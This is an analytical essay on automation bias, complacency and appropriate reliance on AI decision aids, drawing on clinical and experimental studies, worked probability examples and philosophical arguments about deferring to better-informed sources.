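Using the tool was optional, and about 70% of the doctors consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. If the planted errors harmed only those who did, the effect on them must have been larger than the average effect across all participants.

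The trial shows that doctors can still be misled by wrong advice after 20 hours of training. It had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped. It also had no group working without AI, so the 14 points may include the loss of good advice as well as the harm of bad advice.

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) appraised the mammography experiment, the eye-tracking study and the Qazi trial. He concludes that the evidence of harm from reliance on AI comes from single studies or studies with limited designs, and doesn't establish how large or lasting the effects are. Part of the problem is that wrong suggestions made up 30% of the main mammography test and half of the cases for one group in the Qazi trial. A good tool makes mistakes far less often, so a hospital cannot use these experiments to estimate how many patients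 a real tool would harm.

Users of a more accurate tool won't necessarily catch a larger share of its mistakes. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when a tool was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An experiment in which the tool errs often can therefore exaggerate the total harm while understating how likely people are to follow any given mistake.

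### When the user could not have known

People may also follow a wrong suggestion because they lack knowledge. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, ran a much larger experiment that illustrates the difficulty. They showed 2,784 online workers tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure supposedly extracted by AI but actually written by the researchers. The workers had to accept the figure or mark it as wrong. Four of the seven tables that counted towards the results came with a wrong figure.

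Workers caught 82% of the errors that were simply mistyped numbers and about 77% of those where the figure came from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught only 31% of the errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules to spot.

Automation bias may not explain all of the 69% they missed. One table came with a correct suggestion that looked wrong to anyone unfamiliar with a technical distinction between two ways of counting emissions, and only 21% of workers handled that table correctly. The rest rejected the suggestion, which deference to the AI cannot explain. People who don't know the rules can reject a correct suggestion as well as accept a wrong one, and without a record of their first judgements there is no way to tell how many errors the suggestions caused.

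The workers' attitudes to AI are better evidence that some of them deferred to its suggestions. About 1,200 of the workers had completed a survey on AI and automation a week earlier. Those who viewed AI more favourably accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate overall. The more sceptical workers caught more errors but also rejected more correct suggestions. Beck and colleagues measured these attitudes but did not assign them, so other differences between the two groups may contribute to the result.

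Workers who had to supply the right figure whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong rejected fewer of the AI's suggestions, including fewer correct ones, than workers who only had to mark it. The extra work didn't make their decisions worse overall. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared in a fuller statistical analysis. A bonus for the most accurate workers had no clear effect.

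### Anchoring, confirmation bias and deference to people

Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information one receives. In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that even an irrelevant number pulls people's estimates towards it. Rosbach and colleagues describe a common way to measure the pull, called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (F − I) ÷ (A − I),

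where I is a person's initial estimate, A is the advice and F is the final estimate. If a pathologist first estimates 40% tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50%, the weight is 10 ÷ 20, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 that they adopted it completely.

In a related statistical model of the pathology study's data, the AI's estimate had nearly as much influence on the final answer as the expert's own first estimate. Its influence grew under time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues take this as evidence of anchoring, but giving the AI's estimate a weight near 0.5 can also be good practice, because the average of two independent, equally reliable estimates is usually more accurate than either one. The weight measures how far someone moved toward the AI's estimate, so judging whether they should have moved requires comparing the estimates with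 the correct answer.

Some researchers treat anchoring on a tool's output as a form of automation bias, but either bias can occur without the other. An anchor can be a number from any source, and a person can study all the evidence and still make an estimate too close to it. A doctor who never opens a patient's file because no alert appeared shows automation bias without anchoring on a number.

Confirmation bias means favouring information that fits what one already believes. A radiologist who suspects pneumonia and accepts a tool's agreement without checking may be showing confirmation bias. It cannot explain why a radiologist who had judged the lungs clear would change the diagnosis to pneumonia to match the tool, because that change goes against an existing belief. Confirmation bias may still follow if the radiologist then looks only for signs of pneumonia.

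Automation bias is hardest to separate from deference to other people. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave 265 physicians eight chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, which was wrong in two cases. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers told some physicians that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. The 138 radiologists performed 40% better with correct advice than with wrong advice, and the internal and emergency medicine physicians performed 38% better. The stated source did not significantly affect either group's accuracy.

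The radiologists rated the same advice lower when they thought it came from AI, but this did not stop them from following it. Surveys of doctors' trust in AI may therefore be a poor guide to what they will do. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* describes a later experiment, with correct advice only, in which physicians rated AI advice higher than human advice.

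Each physician received two wrong suggestions, and individual responses varied widely. The wrong advice misled 28% of the radiologists both times, while another 28% resisted it both times. Among the other physicians, 42% were wrong both times and 17% were right both times. Chance may account for some of the spread, since each physician received only two such suggestions.

These results weaken the claim that people give computers special authority. Much of what looks like automation bias in an advice experiment may be a general readiness to accept advice. The 1999 flight experiment does not settle the question either, because no group had a human assistant to watch the gauges. Skitka concludes from it that the extra omissions were unique to automated settings, but students might have relaxed just as much with a human assistant.

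AI advice can reach a user far more often than a colleague's, and earlier. Gaube and colleagues note that doctors typically ask colleagues for advice after an initial review of the case. A tool can show them its answer before they have looked at anything. Even if people trust a tool no more than a colleague, its advice may have more chances to replace their own search.

### People who reject good advice

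Under-reliance, the rejection of correct output, can be just as harmful. When it comes from distrust of algorithms, researchers call it algorithm aversion. In a 2015 study, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it outperformed human judgement. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the output under extreme stress.

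Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The main comparison used the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the answer against a guide:

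| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to wrong AI advice, share of all these trials | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, share of trials with wrong advice (adjusted) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not switch to correct AI advice, share of all these trials | 45.1% | 44.4% |

Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. They put the ratio at about five to one in the public and more than ten to one among the cadets. If those ratios are right, a military that worries only about blind trust in AI is neglecting the more common error of rejecting correct advice.

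The ratios are probably too high, however, because the count seems to include people whose first answer already matched the advice. The 702 members of the public each had five easier rounds, with AI advice in about 45% of them, which should give roughly 1,580 trials with advice. The analysis has 1,592, so it appears to include all of them. But the researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct, so it should have contradicted the first answer in only about half of these trials. A cadet who was right from the start, received correct advice and kept the same answer would then count as having rejected the advice.

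The same problem lowers the measured rate of automation bias, because someone whose first answer already matched the wrong advice could not switch to it. Among people whose first answer conflicted with the advice, rejection may still have been more common than misplaced acceptance, but these totals don't show by how much.

They also don't show distrust of AI in particular. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it. Both groups also changed their answers about as often after AI advice as after human advice. Rosbach and colleagues cite research on advice in general in which people moved only about 30% of the way towards another person's estimate, when 50% would often be sensible. People may underuse advice from any source and still sometimes follow it when it is wrong.

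The cadets' lower rate of automation bias is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that military training reduces automation bias. The cadets got 77% correct in the practice rounds, against 52% for the public. The difference in automation bias remained after adjustment for practice scores and knowledge of AI. However, the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and people were not randomly assigned to attend West Point.

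### Two cases that test the definition

Suppose a tool marks a scan as clear although the scan shows a tumour, and the radiologist agrees, but she would also have missed the tumour without the tool. If she examined the whole scan carefully and failed to recognise the tumour, she made an error of skill. The hospital table includes this case in f, but it is not automation bias, because the tool's output did not replace her own search.

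If she skipped the examination because the tool had found nothing, she showed automation bias, even though looking would not have saved the patient. Her habit caused no additional harm in this case but may do so in a later one where the tumour is easier to see. Counting changes of mind would miss her in both versions because, if asked for a first judgement, she would have examined the scan and got it wrong, leaving no correct answer for the tool to overturn.

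Suppose another radiologist accepts every result without opening the images, and this time the tool is right. He has not shown automation bias under the 1998 definition, which covers only errors. Jovchevski and colleagues would also exclude his case if nothing available to him contradicted the tool, since they treat contradicting evidence as part of the concept. But he would have behaved the same way if the tool had been wrong. If automation bias is a tendency to let a tool's output replace one's own search for evidence, he has it even when the tool is right.

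That makes the tendency harder to observe, because it doesn't show when the outcome is correct. A researcher would have to record whether he opened the images, or plant a wrong result and see what he does. It also leaves open whether he is making a mistake, which depends on how reliable the tool is, how much work checking would take and how much harm a missed tumour would do.

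## Complacency and the decision not to look

Complacency means checking a tool less often than its reliability and the stakes warrant. A radiologist who never opens the images is therefore making a mistake only if those factors warrant opening some of them. Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025), writing about hospital software, trace complacency to the mistaken assumption that a system is running smoothly.

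Complacency and automation bias are easy to confuse because either can lead to the same error, such as a missed tumour. Complacency concerns whether a person looks at the evidence, while automation bias concerns what the person does with the tool's advice. Suppose a bank clerk opens an applicant's payslips, sees that the tool has understated the income, and still refuses the loan because of the tool's red warning. She checked the evidence, so she wasn't complacent, but she showed automation bias by letting the warning outweigh it. A colleague is supposed to compare the tool's figures with the payslips in one file out of ten. After an uneventful year he checks only one in a hundred, though he overrules the tool whenever the payslips contradict it. If one in ten was the right rate, he is complacent. The two concepts overlap in the files he doesn't open, because there the tool's output also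 replaces his own search.

### The 1993 monitoring experiment

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that automation with constant reliability makes people miss its failures. Forty people completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation. They tracked a target and managed the fuel by hand, while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some, which the participants had to catch themselves. For one group, it caught a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high, while for the other it switched between the low and high levels every ten minutes.

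After about 20 minutes, people whose routine kept changing detected about 82% of the malfunctions it missed, while those with a constant routine detected about 33%. In a second experiment, participants only had to monitor the systems, and they caught failures very efficiently regardless of how reliable the routine was.

The second result shows that the malfunctions were visible enough to catch, and that people missed them when tracking and fuel management competed for their attention. The first result suggests that a change in the routine's performance reminded people to keep watching it. Users of a hospital tool that works equally well month after month get no such reminder.

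### How a run of successes withdraws attention

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) connects complacency and automation bias through attention. A person with several tasks can't attend fully to all of them, and the task that a machine already performs is the easiest to neglect. Someone supervising an automatic process can therefore miss its failures. Someone using a tool that gives advice may read the advice and even glance at the evidence, but put too little effort into comparing them. The review found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not overcome it.

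Parasuraman and Manzey also describe how the neglect can reinforce itself. When a user skips a check and nothing bad happens, the next check seems less necessary. Janhonen and colleagues describe complacency as partly "learned carelessness" and argue that experts are no better protected from it than amateurs, presumably because experts have also seen the tool succeed.

Users of current AI agents describe the same process. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI for *Looks Fine to Me*. One checked the system's work closely at first but stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job. Others said they checked only important work, or stopped checking when they were in a hurry. Some knew they were cutting corners, and one called it a problem of discipline rather than awareness. Another noticed they were doing so only when the AI cited an article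 that did not exist.

Many errors are harder to notice than an invented article. In a second study, Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people complete programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes introduced a defect. Participants readily noticed faulty code when it failed visible tests, but they often missed the defect when the code passed the available tests, and were often still highly confident. Users therefore remember some of a tool's unnoticed failures as successes.

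Even an accurate memory can mislead. If a tool is wrong in 4% of cases, independently of one another, the chance that its first 20 answers are all correct is

0.96²⁰ ≈ 0.44.

If a tool has a 4% error rate, nearly half of its users would see no errors in their first 20 cases. Someone who stopped checking then would have little evidence of whether the rate was 4% or close to zero.

### Ten readers and the cancers an AI tool missed

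A tool that marks nothing can also discourage people from looking. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), the eye-tracking study already mentioned, involved ten readers from England's NHS Breast Screening Programme with a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 cases without AI, then six weeks later read the same cases with a commercial AI tool, which marked any area it scored at 10 or more on a 100-point scale of suspicion.

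The researchers chose cases on which the tool was often wrong. It had missed the cancer in 14 and raised a false alarm in another 14. It was right on the other 32, flagging 26 cancers and leaving 6 healthy cases unmarked.

On the 14 cancers that the tool missed, median sensitivity (the share of cancers a reader found) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, so the typical reader found 5 or 6 instead of about 10. The readers' eyes also paused on the images slightly less often with AI, 0.44 times per second instead of 0.47. In *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, Hall (2026) quotes the team as linking the undetected cancers to "reduced search effort and fewer pauses".

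A 6% drop in the rate of pauses seems too small to explain why detection fell by almost half. Some readers may have looked straight at a tumour and dismissed it because the tool had not marked it. That would be automation bias without complacency, but an average rate of pauses cannot show whether readers dismissed a tumour or failed to look at it.

Among healthy women whose scans the tool wrongly flagged, the median share whom readers correctly cleared rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it, whereas simply following the tool would have led readers to recall more of these women for tests. If readers had become more reluctant to recall anyone, that would explain why they both cleared more healthy women and found fewer of the missed cancers. Because everyone read without AI first, the study also can't separate the tool's influence from other differences between the two rounds.

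The readers had little previous experience with AI, according to Hall, so years of using a reliable tool cannot have made them careless. With long use, the effect might grow, or readers might learn where the tool is weak.

### Does "complacency" explain anything?

In *Human factors and folk models* (2004), the safety researchers Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel criticise concepts such as complacency as circular, because they often relabel the outcome they are supposed to explain. For example, an accident investigator might write that a crew missed a warning because they were complacent, when her only evidence of complacency is that they missed the warning.

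Some research is open to this criticism. Singh, Tiwari and Singh, who ran a flight simulation with 120 non-pilots, define complacency as the "inability to detect an automation malfunction". By that definition, a person who watches every gauge but can't read one of them is complacent. The definition also makes it impossible to ask whether complacency causes missed malfunctions, because it treats the two as the same thing.

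Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008 that such concepts are scientifically useful if researchers can measure them and test predictions about them. For complacency, that means recording how much people look separately from what they miss. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey did this in *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008). Their 24 participants supervised a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. The researchers recorded how much of the information needed to verify each diagnosis the participants opened, and found that they generally opened too little. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, participants who made a commission error by following it tended to have checked especially little, but some people who checked too little did not make this error.

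That finding is not circular, because the study could have found that checking and error were unrelated. The 1993 experiment is more open to the charge of circularity, since Parasuraman and colleagues measured how many failures people detected and inferred from this that those people had stopped watching. Even so, the experiment explains more than the label "complacency" does. It identifies two conditions that matter, constant reliability and competing tasks, and a designer can change either of them.

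### When looking less is sensible

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in *Attention and complacency* (2000) that a missed failure does not prove poor monitoring. Someone in charge of ten instruments can look at only one or two at a time, so they should look most often at those that change quickly or fail often, and only occasionally at a reliable one. Even on the best possible schedule, they will miss a failure that comes and goes between two glances. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out how often the person should have looked and show that they looked less often.

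Evidence from mammography supports the objection. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists who read with AI spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast, and they detected cancer more accurately. The researchers describe this as a more efficient search, but someone who measured only the time spent on the rest of the breast might have called it complacency.

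Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often the tool fails. In Taib and colleagues' test, the AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers, or 35%. If readers lose 32 percentage points of sensitivity on those cancers, their overall sensitivity drops by about 11 points (0.35 × 32), and they would need to gain about 17 points on the other cancers to offset it. With a tool that missed only 10% of cancers, the same loss would lower overall sensitivity by 3.2 points, and a gain of less than 4 points on the rest would offset it.

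The best evidence from actual screening favours AI support. Sánchez reports on MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it. Readers may still have missed some cancers because the tool did not flag them, but any such losses were smaller than the gains.

The calculation for the better tool assumes that readers would still lose 32 points on the cancers it missed, but they might lose more. Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard professor who studies visual search, told Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that people miss a larger share of targets as the targets become rarer. About 0.4% of women in a North American screening population have breast cancer. A good tool flags most of those cancers, so cancers are even rarer among the unflagged scans. Readers could therefore miss a larger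 share of them even without trusting the tool too much.

Moray's critics have partial replies. The 1993 experiment included people whose routine was constantly poor, and they should have watched it more closely than people whose routine was poor only half the time. Yet detection was worse under constant reliability, although the pooled result doesn't show how much of the difference came from people with the poor routine. Bahner and colleagues compared people's checking with an explicit standard, but that standard was complete verification of every diagnosis, and Moray argues that a reliable aid may not warrant it. Anyone who uses the word "complacency" therefore still has to specify how much checking would have been right.

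### When a check is worth its cost

A simple rule gives that standard for a single case. Checking is worthwhile when

e × c × L > k,

where e is the chance that the tool is wrong, c is the chance that a check would catch the error, L is the loss from an uncaught error, and k is the cost of checking. The left side is the loss that a check prevents on average. The rule assumes that an unchecked output goes straight through to the final decision.

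Suppose an uncaught error costs $100, a check costs $1, and a check catches 80% of errors. If the tool is wrong 1% of the time, a check prevents an average loss of 0.01 × 0.8 × $100 = $0.80, which is less than the check costs. If the tool is wrong 4% of the time, a check prevents an average loss of $3.20, well above its cost. Checking breaks even at an error rate of $1 ÷ (0.8 × $100), or 1.25%.

With these numbers, a user who never checks the tool is complacent if its error rate is 4%, but not if it is 1%. This holds even if the 4% tool makes no mistakes for a month or the 1% tool makes a serious one. If an error costs 1,000, checking is worthwhile at any error rate above 0.125%, so users of both tools should check.

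Whether a check is worthwhile also depends on the user's ability. A beginner who would catch only one error in five prevents an average loss of 0.8 by checking the tool with the 4% error rate, so the check isn't worth the effort. The tool is no safer when a beginner uses it, so the sensible response is to pass the case to someone who can judge it.

Checking can also do damage, as when the radiologists in the hospital example overruled correct results. If checks lead a user to reverse 3% of the correct outputs from the tool with a 4% error rate, and each reversal also causes a loss of 100, they add an average loss of 0.96 × 0.03 × 100 = 2.88. The remaining benefit is 0.32, which is too little to make checking worthwhile.

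The hardest quantity to know is e, because the same tool can have different error rates for different people. Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications, 9,500 from employees and 500 from self-employed people. Its credit tool is wrong about 1% of the employees and 4% of the self-employed:

| | Applications | Tool's errors | Cost of checking all | Loss prevented by checking all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
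| **Employees** | 9,500 | 95 | 9,500 | 7,600 |
| **Self-employed** | 500 | 20 | 500 | 1,600 |
| **Total** | 10,000 | 115 | 10,000 | 9,200 |

The average error rate is 1.15%, just below the break-even point. A clerk who knows only that average will conclude, correctly by the rule, that checking everyone costs more than it saves, and so will check nobody. But checking only the self-employed, for whom the tool is least accurate, would cost 500 and prevent a loss of 1,600 by catching 16 of the 20 errors.

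Experience is unlikely to correct the mistake soon. To be 95% confident that a tool's error rate is below 1.25%, a user needs about 240 verified outputs in a row without an error. Only about 12 of 240 typical applications to this lender would come from self-employed people, and the tool has a 61% chance (0.96¹²) of getting all 12 right. The clerk needs a separate error rate for the self-employed, measured by someone who has seen far more of their applications.

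## When deferring to a tool is a mistake

Even someone who knows exactly how often a tool is wrong has to decide when to follow it. Over-reliance means accepting an output that one should have checked or rejected, so identifying it requires a standard for when to check or reject. Researchers use three main standards: whether a person's trust matches the tool's reliability, whether they can tell its right advice from its wrong advice, and whether their reliance on it gives the best expected result. The same person can be over-reliant by one standard but not by another.

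### Three standards for reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) treats trust as an attitude, distinct from the behaviour of relying on something. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty trusted their automatic navigation system too much. When it malfunctioned, nobody intervened, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Lee and See also want trust to be specific, varying with the machine's strengths and weaknesses. A clerk with specific trust would rely on the credit tool for employees and be warier of it for the self-employed.

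Even a clerk whose trust in the tool is well calibrated can misjudge how often to follow it. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) show in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that following a tool that is right 70% of the time in only 70% of cases is a poor policy for someone who can't tell its good advice from its bad. On yes-or-no questions, such a person would accept 70% of the correct answers, which gives 49 right decisions in 100, and reject 30% of the wrong ones, which gives 9 more. The total is 58 right decisions, compared with 70 from following the tool every time.

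Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, ask whether people can tell right advice from wrong case by case. Using only cases where the first judgement and the advice differ, they measure how often people switch to correct advice after a wrong first judgement, and how often people keep a correct first judgement against wrong advice. A perfect user would score 100% on both. The rate of automation bias is how often people give up a correct first judgement when the advice is wrong.

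*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) judges reliance by its expected payoff. It imagines a perfectly rational person who sees the case, the user's first judgement and the tool's advice, and picks whichever answer has the better expected result. The appropriate level of reliance is the share of disagreements in which this ideal person sides with the tool. Users over-rely if they side with the tool more often than that, and under-rely if they do so less often. They can also side with it the right number of times but in the wrong cases, which the framework counts as a separate loss.

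They proposed this standard because counting wrong acceptances and wrong rejections can lead to contradictory conclusions. Suppose a tool is right in 90 of 100 cases and its users in 85. The users would do better by always following it, which suggests under-reliance. But if 8 of their 15 mistakes came from accepting wrong advice and 7 from rejecting correct advice, over-reliance looks like the bigger problem.

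Two imaginary radiologists, Ana and Ben, show how the standards can conflict. Working alone, each would read 90 of 100 scans correctly. Their tool reads 98 correctly, and both know these figures. Each disagrees with the tool on 10 scans, and the tool is right on 9 of those. Ana always defers to the tool, while Ben overrules it three times.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Kept a correct judgement against wrong advice | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
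| Switched from a wrong judgement to correct advice | 9 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Right final decisions in 100 | 98 | 97 |

Both know how reliable the tool is, so neither is necessarily misplacing their trust. By Schemmer and colleagues' standard, Ben has shown some ability to tell right advice from wrong, while Ana has shown none. Raees and Papangelis would also fault Ana, since they argue that always following an accurate tool can raise performance without being appropriate. But Ana makes two mistakes and Ben makes three, so a patient who wants the best chance of a correct result should choose Ana.

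The choice may change if some mistakes are worse than others. If Ben's one correct override caught a cancer and his two wrong ones sent healthy women for an extra test, most patients would prefer Ben. He is also more likely to notice if a software update makes the tool worse. An expected payoff can account for both points, so it is the best of the three guides to what a user should do. Schemmer and colleagues' rates are more useful for measuring a skill the user may need later.

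### How good a reviewer has to be

The shares e, f and r show when reviewing a tool's outputs beats following all of them. Always following gives an error rate of e. Reviewing gives e × f + (1 − e) × r, so it is better only if

e × f + (1 − e) × r < e.

Moving the first term to the right and factoring out e gives the override condition:

e(1 − f) > r(1 − e).

The left side is the share of all cases in which the user corrects the tool, and the right side is the share in which the user spoils a correct output. Dividing by e gives the catch rate, 1 − f, that the user has to exceed:

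| Tool's error rate (e) | Catch rate needed if the user spoils 5% of correct outputs | Catch rate needed if the user spoils 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 8% |
| 10% | 45% | 18% |
| 5% | 95% | 38% |
| 2% | no rate is enough | 98% |

If a tool is wrong 10% of the time and its user wrongly changes 5% of its correct outputs, the user must fix more than 45% of its errors to improve on the tool's accuracy. If the tool is wrong only 2% of the time, the same user can't improve on it even by fixing every error, because that would add 2 right decisions per 100 cases while the wrong changes would remove 4.9. As tools improve, a reviewer's value depends more and more on leaving correct outputs alone.

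Schoeffer and colleagues derive a quick test that doesn't require knowing which overrides were right. A tool that is right 98% of the time is wrong in only 2 cases out of 100, so anyone who overrules it more than 4 times in 100 must spoil more decisions than they rescue. They also prove that when a tool is right more than half the time, a reviewer who can't tell its right advice from its wrong advice will never, on average, do better than one who always follows it.

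Measured catch rates can fall below these thresholds. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants received advice from AI that combines several kinds of data. They overrode 40.0% of the wrong advice when it came without explanations and 37.7% when it came with them, a difference that could easily be chance. At a 40% catch rate, reviewing a tool that is wrong 10% of the time helps only if the user wrongly overrides fewer than 4.4% of its correct outputs. Explanations increased appropriate reliance by 2 to 4 percentage points overall, but this seems to be because people followed correct advice more often, since they got no better at rejecting wrong advice.

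Whether users can catch errors also depends on the kind of error. Schemmer and colleagues argue that if a tool's errors are random, users have no pattern to go by and should always follow either the tool or their own judgment, whichever is more accurate on average. This is too strong when users have evidence of their own. A radiologist who plainly sees a tumour can correct a tool's random miss. But the distinction matters for data bias, which produces systematic errors. A user who knows that a tool underrates the self-employed can check its ratings of them more closely.

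### What happened when doctors worked with a tool

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known trial of doctors with a chatbot, which dates from late 2023, when GPT-4 was a leading model. Fifty American physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources, and the rest had only those sources. Graders who didn't know which group an answer came from scored both the reasoning and the final diagnosis. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference well within the range of chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

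The 16-point gap between the doctors and GPT-4 alone doesn't prove that the doctors rejected good advice, because some may never have seen the answers that earned 92%. The researchers had carefully refined the instructions they gave GPT-4 for its solo runs, whereas the doctors had to write their own. Of the 50 doctors, 29 had never used such a model or used one less than once a month. Goh and colleagues suggest training doctors to write better instructions, or building ready-made ones into hospital software.

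Some later trials have found benefits. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with computer-simulated patients. In some consultations, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses. Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and these included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. However, the doctors working without AI could not look anything up, and the study's affiliations include the company that makes the assistant.

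The same trial shows why f is a poor measure of deference. When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it put the same wrong diagnosis first in 55.8% of consultations, compared with 38.8% for doctors who couldn't. The difference was not statistically significant, and even at face value it means most of these shared errors would have happened without the advice.

These trials fit a broader pattern. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that people working with AI do better on average than people working alone, but often do worse than either the person or the AI would alone, whichever is better.

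In a study published in *Science* in October 2026, Microsoft tested MAI-DxO, a much stronger system in which several AI "doctors" propose diagnoses, debate them and choose tests. The Korean news report *의사보다 낫네* (박, 2026) says the system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very difficult published cases, while generalist physicians diagnosed 22% without reference materials and 36% with them. On emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. The report also cites TechCrunch's objection that specialists or teams would normally handle such difficult cases. *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (EconoTimes, 2026) points out that the study was a simulation and did not establish patient outcomes.

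These figures compare the system with physicians working separately, so they give e but not f or r. On the difficult cases e is 17%, so a physician who wrongly changed 10% of the system's correct diagnoses would have to correct more than 49% of its wrong ones to improve overall accuracy. That would be hard for someone who can solve only 36% of the cases alone. A specialist might do better, and a physician may be needed for other reasons, such as examining the patient.

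Breast screening is a clearer success. In the MASAI trial, AI support raised the share of cancers found by about 7 percentage points. Sánchez adds that both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer, so the extra detections did not bring more false alarms. The AI also cut the reading workload by 44%. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer. It shows that AI helps human readers, but because no group had its scans read by AI alone, it cannot show how much those readers add.

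Sánchez finds a similar benefit in colonoscopy. In a trial of 685 patients, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 54.8% of patients examined with AI detection and 40.4% of those examined without it. He contrasts such detection tasks with open-ended diagnosis, where the evidence is weaker. One likely reason is that a mark on an image gives the doctor a specific spot to examine, whereas checking a proposed diagnosis may mean working through the whole case again.

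### Should a better source replace one's own reasons?

Philosophers have long debated how far people should defer to someone who knows more. Linda Zagzebski argues in *Epistemic Authority* (2012) that an authority's belief should pre-empt a person's own reasons, meaning that it replaces them and is not just weighed alongside them. She adapted the idea from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. Applied to a decision tool, the argument runs as follows:

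1. The tool is right about this kind of question more often than the user.
2. A user who weighs the tool's answer against other reasons will sometimes reject it.
3. When the user rejects it, the tool is right more often than the user.
4. The user wants the answer that is most likely to be right.
5. The user should therefore let the tool's answer replace those other reasons.

The weak point is premise 3, which doesn't follow from premise 1. Suppose a tool is right about 90% of scans and a doctor about 70%. The doctor overrules the tool only when a patient has an implant that the tool mistakes for disease, and is right three out of four times. These overrides improve on the tool's results, even though the doctor is less accurate overall. For yes-or-no decisions, premise 3 is false whenever the user is right in more than half of their overrides, so the case for pre-emption depends on the user's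 record of overrides.

Jennifer Lackey objects that pre-emption leaves people with no way to reject an authority's outrageous claim, because they have set aside all their own reasons. A doctor whose tool recommends ten times the normal dose of a drug should refuse because of what doctors know about the drug. A defender of pre-emption can reply that such an absurd recommendation shows that the tool is not an authority on this question. But the doctor can only recognise the absurdity by using the knowledge that the tool's answer was supposed to replace.

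In a later essay on predatory experts, Lackey argues that this kind of deference also makes people easier to exploit. A tool's supplier has motives, even though the tool itself does not. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of financial advisers who steer clients towards the products that earn the biggest bonus. They think the designers of AI advice now often share the user's goals, but a user can't confirm this from a recommendation. Lackey would treat experts as advisers, whose opinions are evidence to weigh. This avoids blind obedience, but users who weigh the evidence badly will make wrong decisions despite good advice. If a tool is wrong 2% of the time, they may do this more often than they correct its errors.

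*Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), by Dan Sperber and colleagues, argues that people have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation. Some assess whether the source is competent and honest, and others assess whether the claim fits what the person already believes. This vigilance is compatible with trust. People walking down a crowded street trust others not to bump into them, but they still keep an eye on them and take more care around someone who isn't looking.

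A user could treat a reliable tool in the same way, following it by default and reopening a case only when something looks wrong. This should keep r low while still catching the most obvious errors. It works less well when errors have no warning signs. A chatbot can give a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, without the hesitation that might expose a person who is guessing. Users also can't check an answer against what they already know if they know little about the subject. Many of the online workers who checked emissions figures lacked this knowledge when an error depended on the reporting rules.

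### A tool that cannot answer for its claims

A specialist can defend a diagnosis when a colleague challenges it, and may lose a medical licence for negligence. A tool may be able to produce an explanation, but nobody can hold it responsible, so it arguably deserves less deference than an equally accurate expert.

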